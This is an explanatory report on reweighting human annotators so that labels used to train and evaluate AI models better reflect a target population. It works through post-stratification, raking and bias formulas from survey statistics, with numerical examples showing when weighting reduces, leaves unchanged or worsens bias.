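# When reweighting annotators reduces bias

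## What is annotator reweighting, and which bias is it meant to remove?

Annotator reweighting is a statistical correction for data that people have labelled. Developers of AI systems pay people, called annotators, to judge things like whether a comment is offensive or which of two chatbot replies is better. These judgements, called labels or annotations, are used to train or test models. Annotators often differ from the people whose judgement the labels should reflect. Of the workers who labelled data for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, 22% were Filipino and 22% Bangladeshi. Reweighting leaves every label as it is but changes how much each one counts, giving more influence to groups that are underrepresented among the annotators.

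The method comes from survey research. In many countries more women than men answer surveys, so pollsters weight the responses to match each sex's share of the population. In *Position*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) proposed doing the same with annotators. They also considered recruiting a more varied group, which is hard because many people don't want to label data. Another option was training annotators to label more alike, but this is expensive and suppresses differences that may be worth keeping.

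### Nine annotators and one comment

Suppose nine annotators mark a comment as "offensive" or "not offensive". Six are type A and three are type B, and type B people take offence more readily. The population whose views the labels are meant to represent is half A and half B. This set-up follows a simulation in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025), but the labels are only an illustration. One A annotator and all three B annotators choose "offensive", which makes four out of nine, or 44%.

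The nine people are the annotator pool. The people whose judgements the labels should represent are the target population. Type is the weighting characteristic here; in practice it would be something like age or political view. Annotators who share a value of it form a stratum. Each stratum gets a post-stratification weight, which is its share of the target population divided by its share of the pool:

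| Stratum | Share of population | Share of pool | Weight | "Offensive" labels | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 6/9 | 0.75 | 1 of 6 | 0.75 of 4.5 |
| B | 1/2 | 3/9 | 1.5 | 3 of 3 | 4.5 of 4.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | | 4 of 9 (44%) | 5.25 of 9 (58%) |

The majority label flips from "not offensive" to "offensive", though nobody has changed their mind.

Pool bias is the average label in the pool minus the average label the target population would give. If the A annotators judge as A people in general do, and the B annotators as B people do, the population figure is 58%, the pool bias is minus 14 percentage points, and the weights remove all of it. (Had the two types judged the comment alike, the weights would have changed nothing.)

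Unequal weights also make the average somewhat less precise, because it depends more on fewer people. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted labels that would give the same precision. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) gives the formula as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here, this approximation gives 81 divided by 10.125, or 8, so reweighting loses about as much precision as dropping one of the nine labels would.

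### Weighting on several characteristics

With one characteristic, the calculation is then complete. With several, the analyst can cross them, so that each combination, such as women under 30 with a degree, becomes a stratum with its own weight. This is still post-stratification in the strict sense. It requires the population share of every combination, and it fails if nobody in the pool belongs to a combination that exists in the population. Kolenikov (2016), in *Post-stratification or non-response adjustment?*, advises at least 50 respondents per cell and doubts that most surveys can cross more than two characteristics. By that standard, a stratum of three annotators is far too small for a reliable estimate on a single comment, and weights work better over a whole dataset.

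Raking is the usual way to avoid this problem, because it needs only the population's distribution on each characteristic separately. Pew Research Center's *Weighting Online Opt In Samples* (2018) describes it as the most prevalent weighting method in opinion polling. Suppose the population is 48% male, and 40% of it has a high-school education or less. The analyst first adjusts everyone's weight so that the weighted sample matches the population on sex, then adjusts the weights again to match it on education. The second adjustment usually disturbs the first, so the analyst repeats both in turn until the sample matches on both characteristics.

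Kolenikov compares raking with post-stratification on an invented survey of university alumni with two graduation years and two levels of degree. Post-stratification reproduces the four known group sizes exactly, for instance 10,000 bachelor's graduates from 2007. Raking, which uses only the totals for each year and each degree, gives 9,954 for that group and is also off by 46 people in each of the other three. The error is small here, but it may not be when characteristics interact strongly.

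In the same example, women reply more often than men, and neither method's weights account for sex, so women remain overrepresented. If women and men with the same degree and year would answer a question differently, the weighted answer is still biased. This is called within-stratum bias, and it remains because annotators differ from the population members of their own stratum.

### Three places to put the weights

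The table above uses the weights to compute an average. A weighted average suits any summary of labels, such as the share of people who find a comment offensive or a model's score on a test set.

A second option is to apply the weights during training. A model learns by reducing its loss, which is the total of the penalties for predictions that miss the labels. The developer can multiply each penalty by the annotator's weight, so that a miss on a B label adds twice as much to the loss as the same miss on an A label.

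The developer can instead copy labels, as Eckman, Ma and colleagues do in their PAIR method. Multiplying the weights 0.75 and 1.5 by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so the developer duplicates each B label once. The comment now has twelve labels, six from each type. If the loss is a sum of penalties, duplicating a label has the same effect as giving it a weight of 2. But copying requires whole numbers, so weights of 1.6 and 2.4 would both be rounded to 2. The twelve labels also still come from nine people, so a margin of error calculated as if they were twelve separate judgements will be too narrow.

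Whether weights are applied in the loss or in the evaluation can affect what a developer notices. *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (2026) reports an experiment on population health data, where the weights belong to survey respondents, not annotators. Models trained with and without weights in the loss performed nearly the same on an unweighted test. On a weighted test, the weighted model scored higher, but the confidence intervals overlapped. The paper recommends weighting the evaluation first if only one change is possible. That seems sensible for annotation too, since a test set with the same skew as the training set will tend to hide the problem.

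### Random error and pool bias

Any average of nine labels is shaky, and it is tempting to treat an unrepresentative pool as more of the same trouble, curable with more labels. It isn't. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, divide a single label into parts in a way that makes the difference plain:

label = baseline for the item + shift that goes with the annotator's demographic profile + residual

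The residual is whatever is peculiar to that person, and it averages zero. If residuals are independent and each has variance σ², the average over n annotators has residual variance σ²/n, which approaches zero as n grows. Adding annotators does not remove the demographic shifts, because their average depends on the pool's mix of people. An unrepresentative pool therefore gives a biased average, however large it is.

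Suppose the annotators in the example were drawn at random from a very large pool that is two-thirds A, with each type as likely to say "offensive" as before. The standard error, the typical size of the random error, would be about 17 points with nine annotators and about half a point with 9,000. The extra labels would make the estimate more precise, but the average would still be near 44%, while the population's figure is 58%.

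Election polls show how large the effect can get, because they can be checked against the election results. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, studied a survey of 60,000 American adults around the 2024 presidential election. The pollster had picked respondents to resemble the adult population on traits such as gender and race. In Texas, 4,222 people took part, but Chooi estimates that their responses were about as informative about Donald Trump's vote share as a random sample of 19. Vermont's 85 respondents were equivalent to a random sample of 12. Across all the states, samples of 85 to 4,222 people were equivalent to random samples of 12 to 22. These figures include people who did not vote, but that explains little of the error, which was typically 13 points in a state among all respondents and 12 among validated voters.

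*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) found the same pattern in another field. Two very large surveys reported far more statistical confidence than a small traditional poll but were far more biased.

Labelled datasets can suffer from both kinds of error. Each item typically gets only a few labels, so random error is large, and *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) argues that crowdworking platforms do not represent most populations of interest. It adds that many projects, unlike ordinary polls, set no limit on how much one person may label, so a dataset can disproportionately reflect its most prolific contributors. If a stratum has a third of the annotators but supplied a tenth of the labels, weights for a dataset-wide average would have to be calculated from its share of the labels.

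### When there is a right answer

Pool bias is measured against the population's average label, which is the wrong standard for some tasks. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate two cases. In the first, each item has a single true label and every departure from it is error, whether the cause is a confusing item, an annotator's lasting tendency or a moment's distraction. For example, someone without medical knowledge may always mark as false the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures, and each of those labels is wrong. In the second, each annotator has their own true label, and error means failing to express it. If one person always finds the remark "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does, neither has made a mistake.

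"Bias" therefore means two things. For the medical claim, it is the gap between the average label and the truth. If the pool were full of nurses, weighting it to match the general public would bring the labels closer to public opinion and probably further from the facts. For the remark, there is no truth beyond what people think, so bias is the gap between the pool's opinion and the population's, which reweighting is meant to remove.

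Chew and colleagues analysed 500 pairs of sentences for which four annotators had judged whether one sentence followed from the other. The error rate varied mostly from item to item when they counted departures from the consensus label as errors, but almost entirely from person to person when they counted labels that annotators themselves later rejected. Four annotators are too few to measure differences between people well, but the contrast suggests that the definition of error can affect where the error seems to come from.

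Often the designer settles the matter by deciding what the labels are for. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) distinguishes prescriptive labelling, which enforces one interpretation, from descriptive labelling, which measures how legitimate judgements vary. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) asks what role annotators play when developers train chatbots on human ratings. If they extend the designers' judgement to new cases, the best annotators are those who would decide as the designers would. If they supply evidence about facts, they need expertise. If they are evidence of what a community thinks, or hold some authority to decide on the public's behalf, a representative pool matters, and Coyne allows that weighting by group may be appropriate. The wording of the question can change the annotators' role. For example, matching annotators to census data would not help answer "Which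 best fits company policy?"

### Whose judgements?

Even for plainly subjective tasks, someone has to decide which population the labels should represent. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter ask whether it is the people who use a model or the people the model affects, and they leave the question for later work. Reweighting can't answer it, because the weights can't be computed until the target population is chosen.

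*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a survey of 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. The paper weights respondents to the age and education of AI users, which it estimates by combining census data with published adoption rates. Zou argues that the usual practice of weighting to all American adults would add bias, because adoption rises with education and falls with age, so the weights would pull a sample of users towards the profile of non-users.

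With Zou's preferred weights, ChatGPT is the main assistant for 58% of users, close to the unweighted 60%. Weighting to all adults instead lowers ChatGPT's share to 52% and raises Gemini's from 25% to 31%. Across four headline results, switching to all adults moves the estimates by an average of 3.6 points, while dropping the weights moves them by 0.6. The effective sample size falls from about 1,800 to about 620. Zou has no outside record of which assistants people use, so these numbers show how sensitive the results are to the weighting, but not which version is accurate. The argument for the narrower target is logical, since a person who uses no assistant has no main assistant.

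That logic doesn't automatically apply to annotation, because people who never visit a forum can still have a view on whether a comment there is offensive, and for some purposes their view should count. But the mechanical problem remains. If every annotator is a heavy internet user, weighting them to match all adults gives the few older annotators a great deal of influence and uses their judgments to represent older people who are seldom online and may judge differently.

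Reweighting also requires data on the target population, and the available data may describe a different one. In *Weight a Minute*, Stewart, Brantner and colleagues (2025) simulated a diabetes drug trial and weighted its patients to match several datasets used to represent the diabetic population, ranging from a specialist registry to figures for the whole United States. The more a dataset differed from the intended patients, whose mean age was 63 compared with 39 in the national figures, the further the weighted estimate was from the right answer. In their account, the weighting worked each time, but for the population the dataset happened to represent. A developer who wants labels that reflect the users of one forum has the same problem, because the census has good data on adults in general but none on that forum's users.

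## What exactly must be correlated with what?

Weighting may change nothing even when a developer has chosen the right target population and has good data on it, because many of the differences between annotators and other people don't affect the labels. For example, having too many left-handed annotators would hardly change which comments the group labeled offensive.

Eckman and colleagues explain pool bias with two propensities, the propensity to take part in labelling and the propensity to give a certain label, in a diagram adapted from a 2006 paper by the survey researcher Robert Groves. If a trait influences both, they become correlated and the labels are biased. Their survey example is a health insurance questionnaire that researchers hand out in doctors' waiting rooms. People there are more likely to receive the questionnaire and also more likely to be insured, so the survey overstates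 coverage. In their annotation example, a keen cyclist who is annoyed by cars parked in bike lanes may be more willing to label photos of possible violations, and also more likely to see a violation where others don't.

Uneven participation can bias labels even when the trait that affects who takes part is not the one that affects how people label, as long as the two traits correlate. Suppose people with free afternoons sign up more often. Free time doesn't affect how anyone judges swearing, but older people judge it more harshly and also have more free afternoons. The pool will then include too many older people, and its labels will be too harsh. Weighting on either trait would remove this bias. Weighting on age works because free time makes no difference to how people of the same age judge swearing. Weighting on free time also works, since older and younger people with equal free time are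 equally likely to take part.

Weighting adjusts the mix of traits among annotators, so it can only correct for traits that the developer has recorded, directly or through a close proxy. It doesn't change how traits influence participation or labels.

### The bias formula

Two numbers per person are enough to make this exact. Let r be a person's participation propensity, the probability that this member of the target population ends up in the pool. Let Y be the label they would give a particular comment, 1 for "offensive" and 0 for "not offensive". Someone with twice the propensity is twice as likely to be in the pool, so the pool's average label will tend to be close to mean(rY) / mean(r), with the means taken over the whole population. The population's own average is mean(Y). Subtracting it gives:

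pool bias = [mean(rY) − mean(r) × mean(Y)] / mean(r) = Cov(r, Y) / mean(r)

The expression in square brackets is the covariance between the propensity to take part and the label. It is positive if people who are more likely to take part also say "offensive" more often, and negative if they say it less often.

Types A and B again each make up half of the population, but now 30% of A people and 70% of B people find the comment offensive, so the population average is 50%. If two in a thousand A people and one in a thousand B people join the pool, the pool is two-thirds A. The mean propensity to join is 0.0015 and its covariance with finding the comment offensive is −0.0001. Dividing the covariance by the mean gives a bias of −0.067. Calculating the pool's average directly gives the same result, since two-thirds of 30% plus one-third of 70% is 43.3%, which is 6.7 points too low.

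Bethlehem (2020), in *Working with Response Probabilities*, gives this result for random samples in which some people don't respond, and then for self-selected samples, which are closer to annotator pools. He writes the covariance as a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations (SD), which measure how much propensities and labels vary:

pool bias ≈ Corr(r, Y) × SD(r) × SD(Y) / mean(r)

The bias is therefore zero if propensity and label are uncorrelated, or if everyone has the same propensity. It also depends on how much propensities vary relative to their mean. *Multiple Auxiliary Variables in Nonresponse Adjustment* (Kreuter and Olson, 2011) expresses this as the ratio SD(r)/mean(r). If every propensity in the example fell by half, the bias would stay at −6.7 points.

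A pool of a few hundred people out of millions is not biased merely because it is a tiny fraction. *Against All Odds* makes the same point about surveys with low response rates. But a lower average propensity allows a larger bias. Bethlehem calculates that in a survey with a 60% response rate, the bias can't exceed about 0.8 standard deviations of the answers. For a Dutch web survey completed by 170,000 self-selected people out of 12.8 million adults, the limit is 8.6 standard deviations. A yes-or-no label has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so a limit that high doesn't constrain its bias.

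Dividing by mean(r) may also explain a puzzling result in *Support for the Survey Sponsor and Nonresponse Bias*. Researchers sent a survey in the name of either a university or the March of Dimes, an American charity. Support for the charity raised participation to the same extent under both names, yet the bias was larger when the charity was the named sponsor. The study concludes that a simple model with one common cause does not always apply. But the university's survey also had a higher response rate, and the same covariance divided by a higher mean gives a smaller bias. For annotation, this suggests that the sponsor's name and the task description can affect bias even if they don't change which traits make people take part.

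### What weighting removes

Now sort the population into strata, with Pₛ for each stratum's share of the population and a small s on any mean or covariance within one stratum. The covariance splits into two sums over the strata:

between strata: Σ Pₛ × [meanₛ(r) − mean(r)] × [meanₛ(Y) − mean(Y)]

within strata: Σ Pₛ × Covₛ(r, Y)

The between-stratum sum is large when members of the strata with higher participation also label differently. The within-stratum sum covers people who have the same value of the weighting characteristic but differ in both their propensity to take part and their labels.

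Post-stratification makes each stratum count according to its population share, which removes the between-stratum sum completely. But the annotators in a stratum may be unlike the rest of it. By the bias formula, applied to one stratum at a time, their average label is off by Covₛ(r, Y) / meanₛ(r). The bias that remains after weighting is the average of these errors:

remaining bias = Σ Pₛ × Covₛ(r, Y) / meanₛ(r)

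Little and Vartivarian (2005), in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, express the same remainder without propensities. For each stratum, they subtract the true average from the respondents' average and multiply the difference by the stratum's population share, then add up the results. The remainder is zero if the annotators in every stratum are like a random sample of that stratum.

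Suppose that in every age group 10% of people are keen cyclists, who see a violation in 80% of the photos, while everyone else sees one in 40%. The population average is 44%. If cyclists are five times as likely to take the annotation job, they make up 36% of the annotator pool, and the pool's average is 54%. Weighting on age can't reduce this ten-point bias, however unbalanced the pool's ages are, because cyclists are equally overrepresented at every age. Weighting on cycling would remove it, but few developers would think to ask annotators whether they cycle.

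Weighting can also magnify within-stratum bias, because each stratum's error then counts in proportion to its share of the population rather than its share of the pool. If the B annotators in the example were 12 points harsher than B people in general, this would add 4 points to the pool's average before weighting and 6 after.

Real surveys often still differ after demographic weighting. *Health Estimate Differences Between Six Independent Web Surveys* (2023) compared surveys of volunteers with two probability surveys, which invite people at random. The volunteers were less healthy and used more health services. After weighting on standard demographics, 36% of the differences from one probability survey and 50% from the other were still statistically significant. Neither probability survey is perfectly accurate, but demographic imbalance evidently accounted for only part of the gap. The volunteers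 probably also differed from other people of the same age and sex.

*Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) also tries to correct the within-stratum part. It uses signs of reluctance among people who did respond, such as an interviewer's rating of how cooperative they were, to estimate what non-respondents would have said. For instance, if reluctant respondents trust the government less than eager ones, people who refused presumably trust it even less. This is an extrapolation, and the responses can't confirm that the trend continues among people who never answered.

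### How far weighting moves the average

The formulas so far involve people outside the pool, whose labels the developer doesn't have. How far weighting moves the average, on the other hand, depends only on the pool. Let w be each annotator's weight, scaled so that the weights average one, and take all means over the pool:

weighted average − unweighted average = mean(wY) − mean(w) × mean(Y) = Cov(w, Y)

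This is exact for any weights and any labels. It is a special case of a formula for the error of weighted averages that Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives and partly credits to earlier work by the statistician Stephen Senn. As with any covariance, it equals a correlation times two standard deviations:

shift = Corr(w, Y) × SD(w) × SD(Y)

Weighting changes the average label only if the weights are correlated with the labels within the pool. In the example, A annotators have a weight of 0.75 and B annotators a weight of 1.5. The correlation between weight and label is 0.38, the standard deviation of the weights is 0.354, and that of the labels is 0.496. The product of these three numbers is 0.067, which is how much weighting raises the average, from 43.3% to 50%.

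With these weights, the shift is one-sixth of the gap between the two types' label rates, so a gap of 40 points shifts the average by 6.7 points. Even if no A annotator and every B annotator said "offensive", the average would move by only 17 points. If both types said "offensive" half the time, the average would be 50% both before and after weighting, even though two-thirds of the pool is A.

The shift is also zero when the strata are already in proportion, because every weight is then one. Little and Vartivarian write the shift as a sum over strata and conclude that a large reduction in bias requires a trait related to both participation and the outcome. With three or more strata, the shift can be zero even when the strata are out of proportion and their annotators label differently, because the strata's contributions can cancel. For example, if young and old annotators are equally underrepresented,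 and the young are more lenient than average by the same amount that the old are harsher, weighting on age does not change the average.

### When weighting reduces the bias

If weights correlate with labels, weighting changes the average label but doesn't necessarily bring it closer to the population's. Every row of the following table has the same pool of annotators, two-thirds from group A and one-third from group B. In this pool, 30% of A annotators and 70% of B annotators label the comment "offensive", so weighting the groups equally raises the average from 43.3% to 50%. The A annotators label the comment as A people in general would. The rows differ only in how B people outside the pool would label it.

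| B people who would say "offensive" | Population average | Bias before weighting | Bias after weighting | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | −11.7 | −5.0 | Smaller |
| 70% | 50% | −6.7 | 0 | Removed |
| 65% | 47.5% | −4.2 | +2.5 | Smaller, reversed |
| 60% | 45% | −1.7 | +5.0 | Larger, reversed |
| 50% | 40% | +3.3 | +10.0 | Larger |

If b is the bias before weighting and d is the shift, weighting reduces the size of the bias, from |b| to |b + d|, if and only if d has the opposite sign to b and is less than twice as large. The bias vanishes only when d equals −b, which requires the within-stratum errors to be all zero or to happen to cancel. In the table, weighting helps whenever the population average is above 46.7%, the midpoint between the weighted and unweighted averages.

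Little and Vartivarian work with squared bias, which leads to the same condition. They point out that weighting is sure to reduce the bias if it moves the average towards the true value without passing it, but warn that weighting can also make the bias worse.

Worse, the labels, the weights and the correlation between them are the same in all five rows, so the developer can't calculate from the pool whether weighting removes the bias, as in one row, or triples it, as in another. To find out, the developer needs some outside knowledge of how B people who never annotate would judge.

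Such knowledge was available in one case. *RAILS* (2025) weighted volunteers from All of Us, an American health research programme, and compared the results with a national health survey. Weighting reduced the total discrepancy by 45% for where people usually go for care (from 7.15% to 3.95%) and by 28% for self-reported health (from 34.5% to 24.8%). For insurance coverage, it increased the discrepancy by 24%, to 12.5%. The paper describes coverage as the most changeable of the three outcomes, so some of that gap may be due to timing. Even so, the same approach to weighting made the results more accurate for two outcomes and less accurate for a third, which could also happen to a developer who collects several kinds of label from one pool.

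Correcting only one of two imbalances can also increase bias. Suppose half the population is over 50 and half has a degree, and the two traits are unrelated. Older people say "offensive" 20 points more often than younger people with the same education, and graduates say it 20 points more often than non-graduates of the same age. The population average is 50%. If the annotator pool is one-third over 50 and two-thirds graduates, with the traits again unrelated, the shortage of older people lowers the average by 3.3 points and the surplus of graduates raises it by 3.3 points, so the pool's average is exactly right. Weighting on age alone corrects the shortage of older people but leaves the surplus of graduates, which raises the average to 53.3%.

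Kreuter and Olson simulated populations of a million people each. They varied how strongly two traits affected whether people took part and how they answered, drew 500 samples from each population, and weighted on either trait or both. When the two traits biased the average equally in opposite directions, the unweighted average was unbiased. In that case, weighting on only one trait added bias, and weighting on both gave the least bias of any weighting.

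Kreuter and Olson also mention a study of divorce in Wisconsin, where age and number of children each predicted both who took part and how long their marriages had lasted. Weighting on both did not change the estimated average length of marriage. Analysts often compare weighted and unweighted results to judge whether weighting matters, but Kreuter and Olson caution against reading too much into a small change. It may mean that the traits are unrelated to the answers, or that two biases had cancelled each other out before weighting.

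### Meng's correlation between being recorded and the value recorded

Meng arrives at a similar bias formula with one change. In place of the propensity r he uses an indicator R, which is 1 for people whose values are in the dataset and 0 for everyone else. If f is the fraction of the population in the dataset, then:

pool average − population average = Corr(R, Y) × √[(1 − f) / f] × SD(Y)

Bethlehem's formula gives the average bias over the samples that could have resulted. Meng's gives the actual error of one particular dataset, without approximation or any assumption about how people came to be included. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) restates Meng's formula for samples of any kind. Random sampling keeps Corr(R, Y), which Meng calls the data defect correlation, extremely small in a large population, but self-selection doesn't ensure this.

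In the example, the three correlations in this section all describe the same 6.7 points, though they can look inconsistent. The correlation between propensity and label is −0.4. The correlation between being in the pool and the label is about −0.005, because nearly everyone of either type is outside the pool. Within the pool, the correlation between weight and label is +0.38.

A data defect correlation of −0.005 therefore isn't negligible. Meng estimated a correlation of about that size for Donald Trump support in a large survey around the 2016 American election. He calculates that, with that correlation, a sample of 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. In the annotator example, a two-thirds share of A people makes the pool's average about as accurate as that of 56 people drawn at random, however many annotators the pool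 has.

In Meng's framework, weights change the correlation, which now involves R multiplied by the weight, and also multiply the error by a factor that grows with the variation in the weights. In the example, the weights of 0.75 and 1.5 give a factor of 1.06, so the correlation has to shrink by more than about 6% for weighting to reduce the error. It shrinks to zero if there is no bias within strata.

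Nobody can estimate the data defect correlation from the dataset alone, since everyone in it has R = 1. Meng notes that if this were possible, analysts could work out their own error and subtract it. Chooi could apply Meng's formula because the 2024 election results were known, but deliberately left out the survey's weights. The survey team had used those results to calculate the weights, so including them would have corrected the error by construction. The pollster's demographic matching has much the same effect as weighting, so to the extent that it worked, the large remaining errors were within-stratum bias.

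Meng's identity holds only if the recorded values can be trusted. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a defence of a large COVID-19 survey, argues that when there is measurement error, a rising data defect correlation doesn't necessarily mean rising sample bias. Annotation has plenty of measurement error. In one experiment that Eckman and colleagues describe, annotators labelled tweets for hate speech and for offensive language, either on one screen or on two. Those who used two screens found more of both. The formulas still work if Y stands for the label a person would give in that set-up, including any mistakes. But if a badly designed screen makes everyone overlook hate speech, weighting can't correct the error, because the whole population would have overlooked it too.

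### Single items and whole datasets

So far Y has been the label for one comment. Over a whole dataset, the shift is the average of the shifts on the individual items, provided the mix of annotators is the same for each. Positive and negative shifts can cancel. Suppose A and B are supporters of two rival parties, and half the comments insult each party:

| Comments | A rate | B rate | Population | Pool | Weighted pool |
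|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults to B's party | 30% | 70% | 50% | 43.3% | 50% |
| Insults to A's party | 70% | 30% | 50% | 56.7% | 50% |
| All comments | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Across the dataset, party has no correlation with the labels, so weighting on party doesn't improve an estimate of the overall share of comments that people find offensive. But the pool's estimate for each comment is off by 6.7 points, and weighting removes that error. An analyst who checked only the overall rates would miss the error, which matters to anyone who uses the labels to decide which comments to hide.

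Eckman and colleagues argue that it matters more for training labels to represent the population's views across a dataset than on each item, because models are trained to learn patterns that carry over to new items. That seems right when errors vary haphazardly from comment to comment, but it is less reassuring when they depend on the content, as they do here. A model trained on the unweighted labels could learn that insults to one party are more offensive than insults to the other, a pattern that comes entirely from the make-up of the annotator pool.

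Simulations can hide this problem if a trait always shifts labels in the same direction. In the PAIR study, Eckman and colleagues made type B annotators more likely than type A annotators to call any tweet offensive, by adding a fixed amount to one probability and subtracting it from the other. If that amount is 20 points and half the original annotators had called a tweet offensive, the rates become 30% for type A and 70% for type B, as in the running example. If none of them had, the rates become 0% and 20%, since a probability can't be negative, and weighting then moves the average by 3.3 points instead of 6.7. The effect of type varies in size but never changes direction. Eckman and colleagues call this an oversimplification because they expect annotators' traits to matter more when a tweet is ambiguous, not because the effect might change direction.

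A single comment usually has too few labels to check the correlation for each comment separately. If six A and three B annotators each have a 50% chance of saying "offensive", weighting still typically moves the average by about 6 points by chance, nearly as much as the real correction in the example. Grouping comments by topic or target before checking gives a steadier estimate and can still reveal opposite effects that cancel out in the overall average.

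## What happens when the weighting characteristics do not predict the annotations?

Weighting on a characteristic such as age does not reduce a bias that comes from an unrelated trait, as the cyclist example showed. It can also make the estimate less precise and, under some conditions, increase the bias.

### A hidden attitude

Suppose half the population is strict about swearing and half is lenient. Strict people call a certain comment offensive 70% of the time and lenient people 30% of the time, so the population average is 50%. Men and women are equally likely to be strict. Strict people are twice as likely as lenient people to become annotators, and women are twice as likely as men, whatever their attitude. A typical pool of nine then has four strict women, two strict men, two lenient women and one lenient man.

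Two-thirds of the pool is strict, so its expected average is 56.7%, which is 6.7 points too high. The developer doesn't know anyone's attitude but can see that two-thirds of the annotators are women, and so gives each woman a weight of 0.75 and each man a weight of 1.5. But two-thirds of the women and two-thirds of the men are strict, so both groups average 56.7%, as does any weighted mixture of them. The weighting makes the pool match the population on gender but leaves the bias at 6.7 points.

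Gender would help only if it were a close proxy for strictness. In the next table, gender affects participation only through strictness, and strict people are still twice as likely to take part. The first column gives the shares of women and men in the population who are strict, and the second gives the resulting difference between women's and men's labels.

| Strict women / strict men | Difference in labels | Bias after weighting on gender | Share of bias removed |
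|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0 points | 6.7 points | 0% |
| 60% / 40% | 8 points | 6.4 points | 4% |
| 70% / 30% | 16 points | 5.7 points | 14% |
| 80% / 20% | 24 points | 4.4 points | 33% |
| 90% / 10% | 32 points | 2.6 points | 61% |
| 100% / 0% | 40 points | 0 points | 100% |

Weighting on gender would remove only 4% of the bias in this example, even though an 8-point difference between women and men would be easy to detect in a large dataset and a developer might reasonably decide to weight on gender because of it. The share removed is close to the square of the correlation between gender and the hidden attitude, which is 0.2 here.

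### The cost in precision

Weights that don't reduce bias still increase random error. The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a simple formula for the increase, which Kreuter and Olson describe as applying to exactly this kind of ineffective weight:

variance with weights ≈ variance without weights × (1 + cv²)

Here cv is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. For the nine annotators cv² is 0.125, so weighting raises the variance by 12.5% and makes their labels only as precise as those of eight equally weighted annotators. Weighting the type A and type B annotators reduced precision by the same amount, but it also removed a bias of 14 points.

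The loss of precision grows quickly as the pool becomes more lopsided. If 90% of annotators were women, each man would need a weight of 5 and each woman a weight of 0.56. The variance would then be 2.8 times as large, and 900 weighted labels would be only as precise as 324 unweighted ones.

The loss of precision matters less when there are more labels. Root mean squared error (RMSE) measures typical error by combining bias with random error, and is the square root of the squared bias plus the variance. If the strict and lenient annotators are a random draw from a very large pool of the same make-up, weighting nine of them on gender raises the RMSE from 17.8 points to 18.7. With 900 annotators, it rises from 6.87 to 6.89, because almost all of the error is then bias, which weighting on gender barely affects. In a large dataset, the lost precision is therefore a smaller worry than the developer's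 belief that the labels now represent the population.

### Little and Vartivarian's four cases

Kish's formula works well when the weighting characteristic has little to do with the outcome. Little and Vartivarian show that it can be badly wrong otherwise, because weighting on a characteristic that predicts the outcome tends to reduce the variance. They sort weighting characteristics into four cases, given here in terms of annotators:

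| | Barely predicts labels | Predicts labels well |
|---|---|---|
| **Barely predicts participation** | Bias unchanged, variance unchanged | Bias unchanged, variance falls |
| **Predicts participation well** | Bias unchanged, variance rises | Bias falls, variance falls |

In the top right case, weighting reduces random error even though there is no systematic imbalance to correct. A random draw of annotators will still include a few too many older people one time and a few too many younger people the next. If age predicts the labels, these chance imbalances move the average up and down, and weighting to the correct age distribution removes that part of the random error. Weighting doesn't help if age doesn't predict the labels, because the imbalances then don't affect the average.

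Little and Vartivarian tested the four cases in a simulation. They drew samples of 400 people spread about evenly over ten cells, which are what this report calls strata, and let about 52% of each sample respond. When the cells strongly predicted participation, the response rate ran from 6% in the first cell to 98% in the last. When they predicted it weakly, the range was only 50% to 56%. The outcome was a number averaging 26.4, with a standard deviation of about 15, and it either rose steadily from cell to cell or had nothing to do with the cells. They then weighted the respondents so that each cell counted according to its share of the full sample, and repeated the exercise 1,000 times for each combination:

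| Cells predict participation | Cells predict outcome | RMSE without weights | RMSE with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly | Strongly | 7.02 | 1.06 |
| Strongly | Not at all | 1.07 | 1.66 |
| Weakly | Strongly | 1.15 | 0.82 |
| Weakly | Not at all | 1.04 | 1.05 |

In the first row, the unweighted average was about 7 too high, and weighting removed all of that bias. Kish's formula would have given a weighted error of 1.41, a third more than the actual error.

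The increase in error in the second row comes from variance, not from bias that survived weighting. There was essentially no bias to correct, because nothing in the simulation except the cells could influence both participation and the outcome, and here the cells didn't influence the outcome. Weighting made the variance about 2.4 times as large, which is equivalent to reducing the sample from roughly 208 respondents to 87. Kish's formula was nearly right this time, giving an error of 1.61. A hidden trait such as strictness would have added its own bias to both columns.

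In the third row, weighting reduces bias and improves precision. Even a weak link with participation had produced a bias of 0.48, which weighting almost eliminated. That accounts for about a third of the fall in mean squared error, and the better precision accounts for the rest. Little and Vartivarian point out that the gain in precision can be even larger when the weights come from population counts, as in post-stratification, because such weights also remove the sample's chance imbalances.

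They also tried a rule that estimates each average's error from the data and picks the average with the smaller estimate. It chose the weighted average whenever the cells predicted the outcome, and it performed best overall of the three approaches. But in the second case it often chose wrongly, and its RMSE was 1.41, worse than never weighting. The rule also assumes that the respondents in each cell are typical of the cell. If applied to the strict and lenient annotators, it could not detect the 6.7 points, because both averages contain them.

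Kreuter and Olson also found in simulations that weighting can increase error. Some of the simulated traits could raise the odds of taking part twentyfold. When two such traits had weak and opposite effects on the outcome, weighting on both made the RMSE 2 to 10 times as large as it was without weights. Errors from badly chosen weights were much smaller when Kreuter and Olson split each trait into two categories, because the weights then varied less. This is mildly reassuring for annotation, where most recorded characteristics are categorical.

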